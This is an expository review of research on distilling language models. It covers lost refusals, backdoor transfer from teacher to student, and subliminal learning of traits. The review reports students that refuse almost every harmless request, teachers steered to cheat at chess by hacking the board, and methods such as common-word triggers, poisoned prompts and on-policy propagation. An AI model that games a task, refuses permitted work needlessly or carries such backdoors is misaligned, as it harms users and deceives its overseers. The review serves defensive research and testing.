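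Zhang and colleagues partly blame borderline answers. o1-mini often discussed a controversial piece of history, worked through a multiple-choice question about safe behaviour, or carefully played along with an unsafe role-play instead of refusing in one sentence. These answers are harmless, but a student could learn from them to engage with harmful prompts. Another model, Gemma-3-12B, classed 33.1% of o1-mini's answers as borderline and 57.2% as simple refusals.

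With only the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they began. Gemma still complied with more than twice as many prompts as before, but the increase was less than half as large as without filtering. This is the best evidence that the choice of examples matters, though Zhang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. Filtering cut the training set by at least a third, and they report no control that removed the same number of answers at random.

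### Do probabilities carry refusals better than text?

Zhang and colleagues trained on text because o1-mini's probabilities are not available. They had expected logit distillation to do better, since it gives the student more information about each decision. However, they cite contrary evidence from *To distill or not to distill*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026 that compares several forms of distillation. By their account, every form could weaken safety, and logit distillation caused about 50% more degradation than response-based distillation. The submission attributes this difference to greater uncertainty about individual tokens on safety tests and to drift in the meaning of answers. Zhang and colleagues' summary omits the attack success rates behind the 50%, so it is hard to know how large the difference is.

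*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) studied a teacher that had been deliberately poisoned to give biased answers. In one setting, its student gave such answers 4.2 points more often after logit distillation than after training on text. This fits the idea that probabilities pass on more of a teacher's flaws, but giving biased answers is different from failing to refuse harmful requests. Budathoki and colleagues' controls do not settle the question either, because they used the dataset's reference answers rather than text written by the teacher.

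### Students of reasoning models

The models DeepSeek distilled from R1 learned from long reasoning traces, and the results on whether they keep refusing harmful requests are mixed. The largest reported loss of refusals is in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei study. One of its attacks ends the user's prompt with a sentence that imitates a reasoning model's opening thoughts, as if the model had already decided to help. The study reports that distillation raised this attack's success rate against Llama-3.1-70B on AdvBench from 7.9% to 58.6%.

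The student may well refuse less often, but these figures don't show how many of the 51 points come from distillation. DeepSeek lists the student's starting model as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a later release than the Llama it is compared with here. Li and colleagues also count a response as unsafe if either the reasoning trace or the final answer is harmful, and the original Llama writes no separate trace.

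Li and colleagues found that distillation made the students built from Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B more resistant to the same kind of attack. On SORRY-Bench, under a stronger version of the attack, the Qwen3-8B student of R1 complied 9.0% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Qwen's own model in its reasoning mode. The advantage disappeared when the attacker wrote the opening words of the model's response, which some commercial interfaces allow, and the rates rose to 37.3% and 36.5%. The Qwen2.5-32B student began as a base model, so it had little refusal behavior to lose and may have learned some from R1.

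*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) found that distilled reasoning models were more compliant than ordinary instruction-tuned ones on some tests and less compliant on others. On a set of adversarial prompts called HADES, the safety score (100% minus the attack success rate) was 80% for the instruction-tuned models and 20% for the distilled ones. The distilled models' average toxicity score was only slightly higher, at 20.3% compared with 17.7%. When the prompt contained examples that encouraged disclosure, they leaked private details in 49.7% of cases, compared with 96.5% for the instruction-tuned models. They also refused 32% of ordinary questions about right and wrong, while the instruction-tuned models refused 0.5%.

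Kini and colleagues sometimes compare a student with a model other than its starting model. The smallest R1 student began as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, but they compare it with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The starting models may therefore never have made some of the missing refusals.

### Teaching safety through distillation

R1's students were meant to learn mathematics and programming, but other researchers use distillation to teach safety. In deliberative alignment, a reasoning model is given a written safety policy and a request, and generates reasoning about how the policy applies, followed by an answer. The student then trains on the reasoning and the answer without seeing the policy. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested this method with seven teachers and six students in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*.

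Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers on the training prompts, but they did not reliably produce safer students. Small teachers also reduced students' general ability, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student losing 48–57% of it when trained on traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. This loss therefore seems to outweigh the benefit of using a weak but cautious model to teach caution to a stronger one.

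The students were also inconsistently safe. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt and found that, for many of the prompts a student had failed, more than half of its answers were safe. The unsafe answers were closer to what the starting model would have written. When they chose the answer whose internal representation least resembled the starting model's, attack success rates fell by 28–35% on average across three benchmarks. This method also lowered performance by 7.6% in mathematics and 11.4% in general knowledge, and it required generating eight answers per prompt.

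Another option is to train the student on safety data it generated itself, as *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes. This should disturb the student's other abilities less than training on text from another model. With this method, Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, while its reasoning score rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. By contrast, safety data written by DeepSeek's R1 lowered the reasoning score of an 8-billion-parameter R1 student from 67.7% to 64.1%, though teacher-written data improved reasoning in some cases, including Qwen3-8B. After self-training, the smallest R1 student still gave harmful answers 42.2% of the time, down from 50.2%.

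*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the same idea to jailbreaks. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student that receives the plain harmful request, which it normally refuses. The student receives the same request rewritten as a jailbreak and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities as it writes its response. A second loss term, computed on harmless prompts, keeps the student close to its original behaviour.

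Small devices have limited resources for running a separate guard model to check the main model's output. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri et al., 2026) compared several replacements that use fewer resources. Distillation into a soft prompt, a short sequence of learned vectors that the model reads along with the user's text, worked best.

A student can also learn to refuse harmless requests. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on-policy with a larger Qwen3 model as the teacher. The teacher refused 17.5% of harmless requests in a jailbreak dataset, but the version of the method that scores the student's answer as a whole produced a student that refused nearly all of them. Versions that compare the two models token by token did not have this problem.

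Strauss and colleagues trace the difference to a bias in whole-answer scoring. In effect, it replaces the teacher's probability q(v) for the next token v with an adjusted target:

$$\tilde q(v) \propto q(v)\,e^{-D(v)}$$

Here D(v) is the KL divergence between the student and the teacher over the rest of an answer that begins with v. Refusals are short and much alike, so the two models assign similar probabilities to the rest of a refusal, and D is small. Their probabilities can differ far more over the rest of a helpful answer.

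Suppose the teacher opens with "Sure" 82.5% of the time and "Sorry" 17.5%, and D is 3 after "Sure" and 0.5 after "Sorry". The student's target for "Sorry" is then 72%, although the teacher usually complies. D can be much larger for a long answer, and the target for "Sorry" can then approach 100%.

An overcautious teacher doesn't always produce an overcautious student. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher steered so strongly towards refusal that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Its on-policy students learned to refuse harmful requests without becoming overcautious in all four model families tested. These results are a reason to test distilled models on harmless requests as well as jailbreaks, because a student that refuses everything also has an attack success rate of zero.

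### Which explanation fits the evidence?

Researchers have offered four explanations for lost refusals: forgetting, borderline examples, the training format, and flaws in the teacher.

Forgetting means that training on a narrow task overwrites what the student knew. This explanation fits the results of Budathoki and colleagues, whose students usually lost about as many refusals when trained without a teacher as with one. Zhang and colleagues consider forgetting the biggest cause in their experiment, and point out that their students also got worse at school mathematics. Llama's score fell from 70.4% to 62.6%. But it fell to 61.5% when Llama trained only on simple refusals, and that version was much safer than the original. A student can therefore forget mathematics while getting better at refusing, so general forgetting alone does not explain the lost refusals.

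The amount a model changes is also a poor guide to how safe it remains. Kini and colleagues propose that models lose more trustworthiness the further they shift from the original. On toxicity prompts, however, their small distilled model had shifted about as far as one trained with RL (KL divergences of 357 and 346 on neutral prompts), yet average toxicity rose by less than 3 points for distilled models and by nearly 14 for RL models. In Pathmanathan and Huang's experiments, the students gave unsafe answers where they had changed too little.

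Borderline examples explain why filtering helped in Zhang's experiment, but not why the students in Budathoki's experiment lost refusals after training on ordinary instructions. Format made a large difference to Gemma when the training text stayed the same, but it doesn't explain how Zhang and colleagues reversed the damage in two students by changing only which answers the students trained on.

Flaws in the teacher are the least convincing explanation. After distillation, Gemma complied about seven times as often as its teacher, o1-mini, so it had not simply copied the teacher's failures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that distillation amplified them, but they did not test this against refusals from another source. In Budathoki's experiment, the teachers' own refusals may have been weakened, because an appendix describes the teachers as fine-tuned. Fine-tuning the large Gemma with the chat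 template raised its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench from 12.1% to 46.4%. If the small Gemma's teacher had the same training, it refused only slightly more than half of those prompts and had far fewer refusals to pass on than the original model. However, the control without a teacher did just as badly.

Further training seems to disturb refusals with or without a teacher, and the format and content of the examples determine how much. A developer would therefore probably gain more from checking the training data than from looking for a safer teacher.

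### Unreliable judges and small students

All these studies rely on automated judges, and some of the results are odd. In Jahan and Sun's medical experiment, the teacher refused 86% of the harmful prompts, but Llama Guard flagged 66% of the teacher's answers as unsafe. At least half of the answers therefore counted as both refusals and unsafe. Either Llama Guard treated warnings and evasions as harmful, or the two metrics don't measure what their names suggest.

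Zhang and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, against people. In a sample of 300 answers, people marked 136 as unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150. These totals don't show how often people and GPT-4o disagreed on individual answers. On Llama's answers, the shares that GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked as unsafe differed by 1.9 points, which is more than Llama's 1.4-point rise after distillation. Gemma's 16.6-point rise is much too large to be explained by a difference of that size between judges.

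Most of the controlled evidence also comes from small students. Budathoki's students had 2 or 3 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues tested students with up to 14 billion, and found that the attack success rate rose by 8.4 points for Llama-2-13B, 6.8 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.9 for Qwen3-14B. Model family seems to matter more than size within this range, but that doesn't help much in predicting what would happen to a student with hundreds of billions of parameters.

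## Can a hidden backdoor pass from teacher to student?

A backdoor can pass from a teacher to its student but often fails to. The outcome depends mainly on whether the trigger, or part of it, appears in the training data, and on whether the student learns from the teacher's probabilities or only from its text. In some experiments, the student learned the backdoor from the data and hardly needed the teacher.

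### Distillation as a cure

Researchers initially hoped that distillation would remove backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains the trigger, so a student trained only on its responses to ordinary inputs should learn only the normal behaviour. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) applied this idea to image classifiers. The suspect model serves as the teacher, and the student learns from its probabilities on clean images. The images need no labels and can show things outside the teacher's categories.

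Another approach uses the backdoored model as the student. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) trained a backdoored image classifier to match a cleaner teacher's attention maps. These maps show which parts of an image activate a network most.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, took the same approach with language models that classify text. They used a small, clean BERT model to teach backdoored versions of Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen2.5. Each student trained on correct labels, the teacher's probabilities and the teacher's final internal representations. With one common type of backdoor, fine-tuning Llama 3 on clean data without a teacher left an attack success rate of 99.8%. Adding the teacher cut the rate to 2.2%, while accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed (96.1% and 95.8%). The attack success rate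 fell from 99.8% to 6.3% for Vicuna and from 92.9% to 7.0% for Qwen.

This method requires clean training data and a teacher known to be clean. Zhao and colleagues suggest downloading BERT or GPT-2 from its official source, which is reasonable for a task that a small, old model does well, like sorting reviews into positive and negative. A trustworthy teacher for a general chatbot is much harder to find, and a developer who had one might prefer to distil from it directly.

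*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a defense that needs no clean teacher. It applies to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The teacher is a frozen copy of the backdoored model and receives each prompt without the trigger. The student receives the same prompt with the trigger and learns to match the teacher's answer. This works because the teacher rarely misbehaves without the trigger, but the defender has to identify the trigger first, which is often the hardest part.

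### Rare triggers and common words

If distillation on clean data removes backdoors, a developer could distil from an untrusted model without much worry. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested this on six Llama 2 models with existing backdoors, all meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. They used logit distillation on Alpaca, a popular set of general instructions, to train a clean Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters as the student.

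None of the six backdoors transferred to any useful degree. With the trigger present, the students complied with 0.7% to 5.7% of harmful requests, at most 3 percentage points more than without it. Five of the backdoors were fairly weak even in the teachers, which complied only 10% to 37% of the time. The sixth teacher complied 93.3% of the time, but its student complied only 2.0% of the time.

De Muri and colleagues attribute this to the choice of triggers. Attackers usually pick strings that people seldom write, so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident. Such strings appear in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions, so the student gets almost no information about how the teacher responds to them.

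They then tested triggers that combine several words, each common in the training data. The words rarely occur together, so the teacher's written answers look normal. But each word on its own makes the planted behaviour slightly more probable, and a student that learns from probabilities encounters this small shift thousands of times. To check this explanation, they removed every instruction containing any of the words and then gradually restored those instructions. The backdoor transferred better as they restored more. Most of the effect came from instructions with just one of the words, which were by far the most numerous.

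The attacker therefore has to guess what data the developer will use. In the main experiments, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters taught one with 3 billion. The table shows how often the student complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present.

| Data the attacker prepared for | Student trained on Alpaca | On ShareGPT (real chats) | On CodeAlpaca (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
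| Alpaca | 23.9% | 7.8% | 8.9% |
| Alpaca and ShareGPT | 13.8% | 37.7% | 11.8% |
| All three | 16.9% | 59.9% | 36.9% |

Without the trigger, these students complied 2% to 9% of the time. A wrong guess still helped the attacker somewhat, because English datasets share many common words. But in two cases, the rates of 7.8% and 8.9% were no higher than the 9% to 10% for students of a clean teacher, so the backdoor would be of little use.

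The figure of about 60% is also close to this attack's best result on harmful requests. In the fairest comparison with the six older backdoors, which uses the same Llama 2 student and the same data, the new trigger succeeded 25.3% of the time. A Qwen student reached 63.3%, but it complied 45.3% of the time without the trigger, so it had mostly lost its refusals in general. A Mistral student with a Llama 2 teacher complied about 21% of the time with or without the trigger, so it had no working backdoor.

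A harmless backdoor that made the model answer in French transferred more cleanly. The same Mistral student answered in French 68.6% of the time with the trigger and 3.3% without it, so a backdoor can pass between models from different developers.

The developer's training settings matter too. When De Muri and colleagues raised the Llama 3 student's learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005, attack success on harmful requests rose from 23.9% to 59.6%. The student's score on a general knowledge test fell from 60% to 51%, so a careful developer would probably have avoided that setting.

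### Text or probabilities?

If the backdoor passes through small shifts in probability, a student trained only on written answers should mostly not acquire it. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods. They trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger, then distilled them on 3,000 ordinary questions. The table gives the share of triggered requests that each student refused when the trigger was made of common words.

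| Student | Before distillation | Trained on text | Trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Training on text passed essentially none of the backdoor to students. Across four triggers and two kinds of training data, students trained this way refused 1.7% of triggered requests, compared with 2.2% before distillation. This is the best evidence that distillation can avoid passing on a language model's backdoor without using a clean teacher. However, the teachers and students were small, and most of the figures come from a single training run.

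Not every hidden property behaves this way. In the same study, teachers trained on the answers to a science benchmark raised their students' scores on it through text alone, even when the text was just lists of numbers.

The results for rare triggers are harder to reconcile with earlier work. When trained on the teacher's probabilities, the Gemma-4B student learned to refuse 41.5% of requests containing the made-up word "BadMagic" and 44% to 46% of those containing an arbitrary five-digit number. Mansurov and colleagues describe the earlier failures of rare triggers as failures of text distillation, but De Muri and colleagues had also used probabilities, so the two results conflict. Perhaps refusal passes on more easily than compliance with a harmful request, since every chat model can already refuse. The student may also have learned to refuse whenever a prompt contains something odd. Mansurov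 and colleagues did not try other odd strings, so this remains possible.

Many backdoor studies count an attack as successful only if the model produces the planted sentence word for word, which can miss a backdoor that has passed to the student. Every distilled student scored 0.0% on this measure, including the one that refused 85.5% of the time, because the students refused in their own words. The higher figures come from an AI judge, which agreed with human labels on 98% of a sample of 50 answers.

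### When the trigger is in the prompts

Training on text gives much less protection if an attacker can also slip prompts containing the trigger into the training data. The teacher's answers then contain the planted behaviour, and the student learns from them. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put the trigger in 2% of the prompts and compared four methods. Teacher and student were both Llama models with 3 billion parameters, and the planted behaviour was again compliance with harmful requests.

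| Method | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Teacher's probabilities, on the teacher's text | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| The same, with reverse KL divergence | 53.3% | 16.7% |
| On-policy, with reverse KL divergence | 89.2% | 15.8% |

On-policy distillation transferred the backdoor best, although the teacher supplied only probabilities and never wrote a harmful answer for the student to copy. When only 0.5% of the prompts contained the trigger, the attack success rate ranged from 31.7% to 71.7% across four teacher-student pairs, the largest of which had a 32-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student.

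The backdoor transferred even when Fu and colleagues removed all of the student's harmful answers before the teacher scored them. The transfer therefore doesn't depend on the teacher encouraging harmful answers that the student occasionally wrote by chance. In another test, they averaged the teacher's log-probabilities for the triggered and clean versions of each prompt and trained the student on the average. The gap between the student's attack success rate and false trigger rate shrank almost to zero. The probabilities therefore carry the backdoor, but a defender would already need to know the trigger to do this averaging.

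This makes backdoors harder to detect in on-policy distillation. In text distillation, the dataset contains the teacher's harmful answers, so a filter or a patient reader might find them. A developer using on-policy distillation can find nothing wrong in the student's answers and still end up with a backdoored model.

### Inherited or learned from the data?

When the training data contains the trigger, a backdoored student might have learned the behaviour from the examples alone rather than inherited it from the teacher. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) separated these two possibilities in *Inherited or Learned?*. They backdoored Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers with 3 to 4 billion parameters to give a fixed refusal sentence when a prompt contained the string "tq". They then distilled the teachers into students with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained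 the trigger. The loss combined the teacher's text with its probabilities.

They also asked whether the student reacts to "tq" in particular or to any strange string. To find out, they ran each test prompt with the trigger, with each of six other two-letter strings, such as "zx" and "qv", and unchanged. They define selectivity as

$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

where A is the refusal rate with the real trigger and each C is the rate with one of the other strings. A selectivity of 1 means that the model always refuses on "tq" and never on the others, and 0 means that it can't tell them apart.

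In one case, Qwen teachers had learned the trigger "tq" at random positions in the prompt. They refused 96% of prompts containing "tq" and 51% of those containing another string, a selectivity of 0.45. Their students refused 16% and 19%, a selectivity of −0.03, so the backdoor had not transferred. Without this comparison, the students' 16% attack success rate might have looked like weak transfer.

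A drop in selectivity can also mean that the backdoor has spread to more inputs. Gemma students whose teachers had learned the trigger at random positions still refused on "tq" 79% of the time, but they also refused on the other strings 26% of the time, compared with 14% for their teachers.

Sumit and colleagues also trained no-teacher controls on human-written answers to the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the triggered ones. The table shows average selectivity over three runs.

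| Model and trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | No-teacher control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, at the end | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, random | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama, at the end | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, random | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Gemma, at the end | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma controls learned the backdoor from the 150 examples almost as well as the distilled students did. The Llama teachers' selectivities ranged from 0.09 to 0.61, yet all their students ended up near 0.91. It seems that these students learned from the data which strings to react to, and that the teacher's own backdoor made little difference.

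Triggers at random positions were harder to learn. The Llama and Gemma students did considerably better with a teacher than without one, and the Qwen student failed either way. Sumit and colleagues suggest that 150 examples are enough for a trigger at the end because it always appears in the same setting, while a trigger inside the prompt appears in 150 different settings.

Qwen's student, the smallest, also needed its teacher's help to learn the backdoor when the trigger came at the end, though the teacher may not have passed the backdoor on. A version trained only on the teacher's text reached a selectivity of 0.40, compared with 0.01 for the control. Both were trained on the same refusals to the 150 triggered prompts, and only the answers to the 2,850 clean prompts differed. The teacher's text was easier to learn than the human answers used for the control, which may have left the student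 more capacity to learn the poisoned examples. If so, answers from a clean teacher might have helped just as much, which would be worth testing.

The position of the trigger in the training data also determined where it worked. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of the prompt also refused when it was inside the prompt, 44%, 84% and 89% of the time in the three runs. Their students refused 85% to 88% of the time when the trigger was at the end, but only 10% to 14% when it was inside. The controls showed the same restriction.

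A developer can therefore check the teacher thoroughly and still end up with a backdoored student. The controls match the situation of someone who trains on a ready-made file of prompts and answers, where an attacker may have written both. For Qwen with the trigger at the end, 150 triggered prompts out of 3,000 were enough to backdoor the student, but 60 were too few. The experiment can't show whether the number or the percentage matters. If it is the number, 150 examples would be much harder to notice in a dataset of 800,000.

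When the data contained no triggered prompts, selectivity stayed within 0.004 of zero in every family. This is only weak evidence that rare triggers don't transfer through clean data, because Sumit and colleagues counted only refusals that began with the exact planted sentence. The same kind of scoring missed every backdoored student in Mansurov and colleagues' study.

### Attacks shown only in classifiers

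Some of the most worrying results come from language models that only classify text, for example by sentiment. In *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained students on clean data from backdoored teachers. Ordinary triggers succeeded 100% of the time in the teacher but less than 20% of the time in the students. Triggers chosen with the help of a simulated distillation succeeded between 60% and almost 100% of the time in BERT, GPT and OPT students. The attack assumes that the developer uses the data and the type of model that the attacker expects. It is also easier to push a classifier towards one of a few labels than to make a chatbot write a harmful answer.

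In image classifiers, a backdoor can stay inactive in the teacher and become active only in the student. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Taught Well Learned Ill*, optimised a teacher so that it classified images containing the trigger correctly, but students distilled from it on clean images misclassified them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the attack succeeded 1.5% of the time in the teacher and 77% to 99.9% in its students. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, which has larger images, the rates were 2.1% in the teacher and 53% to 92% in the students. The students had different architectures from the teacher, and the attack worked with three kinds of distillation. Two standard detection methods failed to find the backdoor in the teacher.

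A student image classifier can also acquire a backdoor when its teacher is clean. Adding a mark to some training images and labeling them wrongly has little effect if the student learns mainly from the teacher, because the teacher ignores the mark. Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *How to Backdoor the Knowledge Distillation*, found that attack success fell from over 80% to almost zero as they shifted the student's training from the labels to the teacher's probabilities. They then altered the marked images slightly so that the clean teacher misclassified them too. The student learned to associate the mark with the wrong class, and attack success stayed above 70% even when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities alone.

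Nobody seems to have reproduced either of these image attacks in a language model. Both depend on adjusting pixels by tiny amounts, and Cheng and colleagues point out that such methods don't carry over directly to text, which consists of separate words. The attacks are a reason to look for the same weakness in language models, but they don't show how likely it is.

### What to test in teacher and student

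A developer who suspects a particular trigger should test teacher and student on the same prompts, as Sumit and colleagues recommend. The developer should run each prompt with the trigger, with several similar strings in its place, and with nothing added, and should try the trigger in more than one position. Someone who tested the Gemma students only with "tq" inside the prompt would have seen a refusal rate of 10% to 14% and probably concluded that distillation had removed the backdoor. Because students paraphrase, an AI judge should score the answers alongside any exact matching.

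The developer can then train a control model on the same data without a teacher. If the control also has the backdoor, replacing the teacher won't help, and the developer has to clean the data. This check takes little compute for small models. The whole study by Sumit and colleagues, including discarded runs, took about 300 GPU hours on single graphics cards.

Usually, though, the developer doesn't know what the trigger might be, and these tests can't find an unknown one. Searching the prompts for recurring strange strings should catch a trigger like "tq", but not one made of common words. Text distillation on prompts from a trusted source, with a filter on the teacher's answers, seems the safest choice on current evidence, which comes from small models. Chen and colleagues advise running backdoor detection on the student even if the teacher has passed it. That is sensible for language models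 too, because a clean result for the teacher doesn't show what the student learned from the data.

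## Can a teacher pass on traits through data that look harmless?

A teacher can pass on a preference, a skill or a tendency to cheat through data that contain no recognisable trace of it, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. This works best when teacher and student start from the same weights, and usually fails when they do not. Unlike a backdoor, such a trait normally needs no trigger, so a test for the trait can detect it in the student's ordinary behaviour.

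### Preferences hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and Nature published a version in 2026. They created a teacher by giving a chat model a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, stating that it loved owls. The teacher continued short sequences of numbers, and the researchers discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers. They fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model without the owl prompt, on the remaining sequences. They then asked the student 50 questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word." As a control, they trained other students on sequences from a teacher with no owl prompt.

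Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* that the owl teacher's students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the model did before training. Traits also passed through computer code and step-by-step mathematical reasoning. Teachers fine-tuned to be broadly malicious passed on this trait through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

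The team called traits like favourite animals simplistic, Nature Asia reports, and later experiments tested more serious ones. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) used a chess game that a model can win only by hacking it, for example by overwriting the board. The researchers steered a Qwen teacher to cheat and trained students on 100,000 of its number sequences. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that had not learned to cheat.

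A skill can pass in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to ordinary instructions after removing anything about counting or spelling. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts scored 26.6%. When both teacher and student trained only their attention layers, the student reached 59.8%. These results show that such transfer is possible more than that it is likely, because few developers train only the attention layers and the chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities rather than its text.

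Mansurov and colleagues, whose teachers passed on benchmark knowledge through numbers, ran a similar control. Their smallest student scored 29.8% on the science benchmark GPQA after training on numbers from a teacher that had seen the questions, and 28.3% after training on numbers from one that had not. The difference is three questions out of 198. The evidence is stronger on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the two students scored 56.3% and 47.4%. Part of that gap, however, arose because the control student's score fell from 50.0% during training.

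### What the theorem guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why shared starting weights matter. Suppose a teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step that strengthens a trait. If the student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that step either strengthens the trait or leaves it unchanged, to a first approximation.

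In symbols, let g be the gradient of a loss that falls as the trait gets stronger, and let ε and η be small step sizes. The teacher's weights change by Δθ_T = −εg. Let J be the Jacobian, a table of how much each output on the training inputs changes when each weight changes. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write the student's step in a form equivalent to

$$\Delta\theta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta\theta_T$$

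The student's trait loss therefore changes by about

$$g^{\top}\Delta\theta_S = -\eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert Jg \rVert^2 \le 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the loss cannot rise. The choice of inputs affects only J, so the result holds for unrelated data.

Suppose a teacher and a student start as copies of a model with two weights, both zero. The model's trait has strength 3w₁ + w₂, and on some unrelated prompt it outputs the number w₁ + 2w₂. One training step of size 0.1 on the trait moves the teacher's weights to (0.3, 0.1), which raises its trait by 1.0 and its number by 0.5. The student is trained only to match the teacher's number. One step of the same size moves its weights by 0.1 × 0.5 × (1, 2), or (0.05, 0.10), which raises its trait by 0.25. The table shows what happens when the number depends on the weights in other ways.

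| Formula for the number | Change in teacher's number | Change in student's weights | Change in student's trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ + 2w₂ | 0.5 | (0.05, 0.10) | 0.25 |
| w₁ − 2w₂ | 0.1 | (0.01, −0.02) | 0.01 |
| w₁ − 3w₂ | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Teacher: w₁ + 2w₂; student: w₁ − 4w₂ | 0.5 | (0.05, −0.20) | −0.05 |

The bottom row represents a student with a different base model. Its number and its trait are connected differently, so copying the teacher's number weakens the trait. The theorem rules out this weakening only when the student and teacher have the same starting weights.

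Even then, it guarantees no minimum amount of transfer. With the formula w₁ − 3w₂, the teacher's change doesn't change the number, so nothing passes on. Zhang and Chen found something close to this in small image classifiers. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student to match only the teacher's outputs for handwritten digits. Convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch, passed on essentially none of the confusion, while a narrow, fully connected network passed on about 41% of it.

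The theorem also covers only the first step. J changes once the student's weights move, so the next step may point in a different direction. Zhang and Chen found that students learned more as the teacher moved further from the shared starting point, up to a limit beyond which they learned less. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the mathematics to many steps and finds that part of the alignment remains, but drifting weights and the influence of other training examples break the strict guarantee.

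Experiments must therefore show whether the student keeps moving towards the trait. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this with a teacher that had learned to recognise digits. The student matched three extra outputs, unrelated to any digit, on images of random noise. It still recognised 55.3% of real digits on average over 100 runs, where guessing would give about 10%. The directions that improved the match and digit recognition were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but they were slightly aligned on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component at each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the extra outputs just as well. Very weak alignment was therefore enough to pass on the trait, at least in this small network.

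Learning from text is also harder for students because written numbers are only random samples from the teacher's probabilities. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples. It treats the student's task as recovering a signal from noise, where errors too small to notice in one step can dominate after many steps.

### How numbers can carry a love of owls

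A prompt about owls slightly changes how likely the teacher is to write each number. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a preference gap, which is the log-probability of a sequence under the owl prompt minus its average log-probability under neutral prompts. Averaged over the teacher's own sequences, the gap equals a KL divergence, so it is positive whenever the prompt changes the probabilities of the numbers at all. A student that starts with the same weights has the same accidental links between owls and numbers, so it can predict the teacher's numbers better by becoming more like a model that loves owls.

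Some sequences carry more of the trait than others. Liu and colleagues sorted sequences into six groups of 10,000 by preference gap and trained a student on each. Qwen students trained on groups with large gaps preferred owls much more strongly than those trained on groups with small gaps. Among Llama students, only the group with the largest gaps had an advantage.

Other researchers have looked for the tokens responsible. Zur and colleagues proposed that "owl" and certain numbers are entangled, so that raising the probability of one raises that of the other. But Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer after removing the entangled tokens, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the effect to rare divergence tokens, the places where teachers with different preferences would write different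 numbers. When they left these tokens out of the student's training, the effect disappeared.

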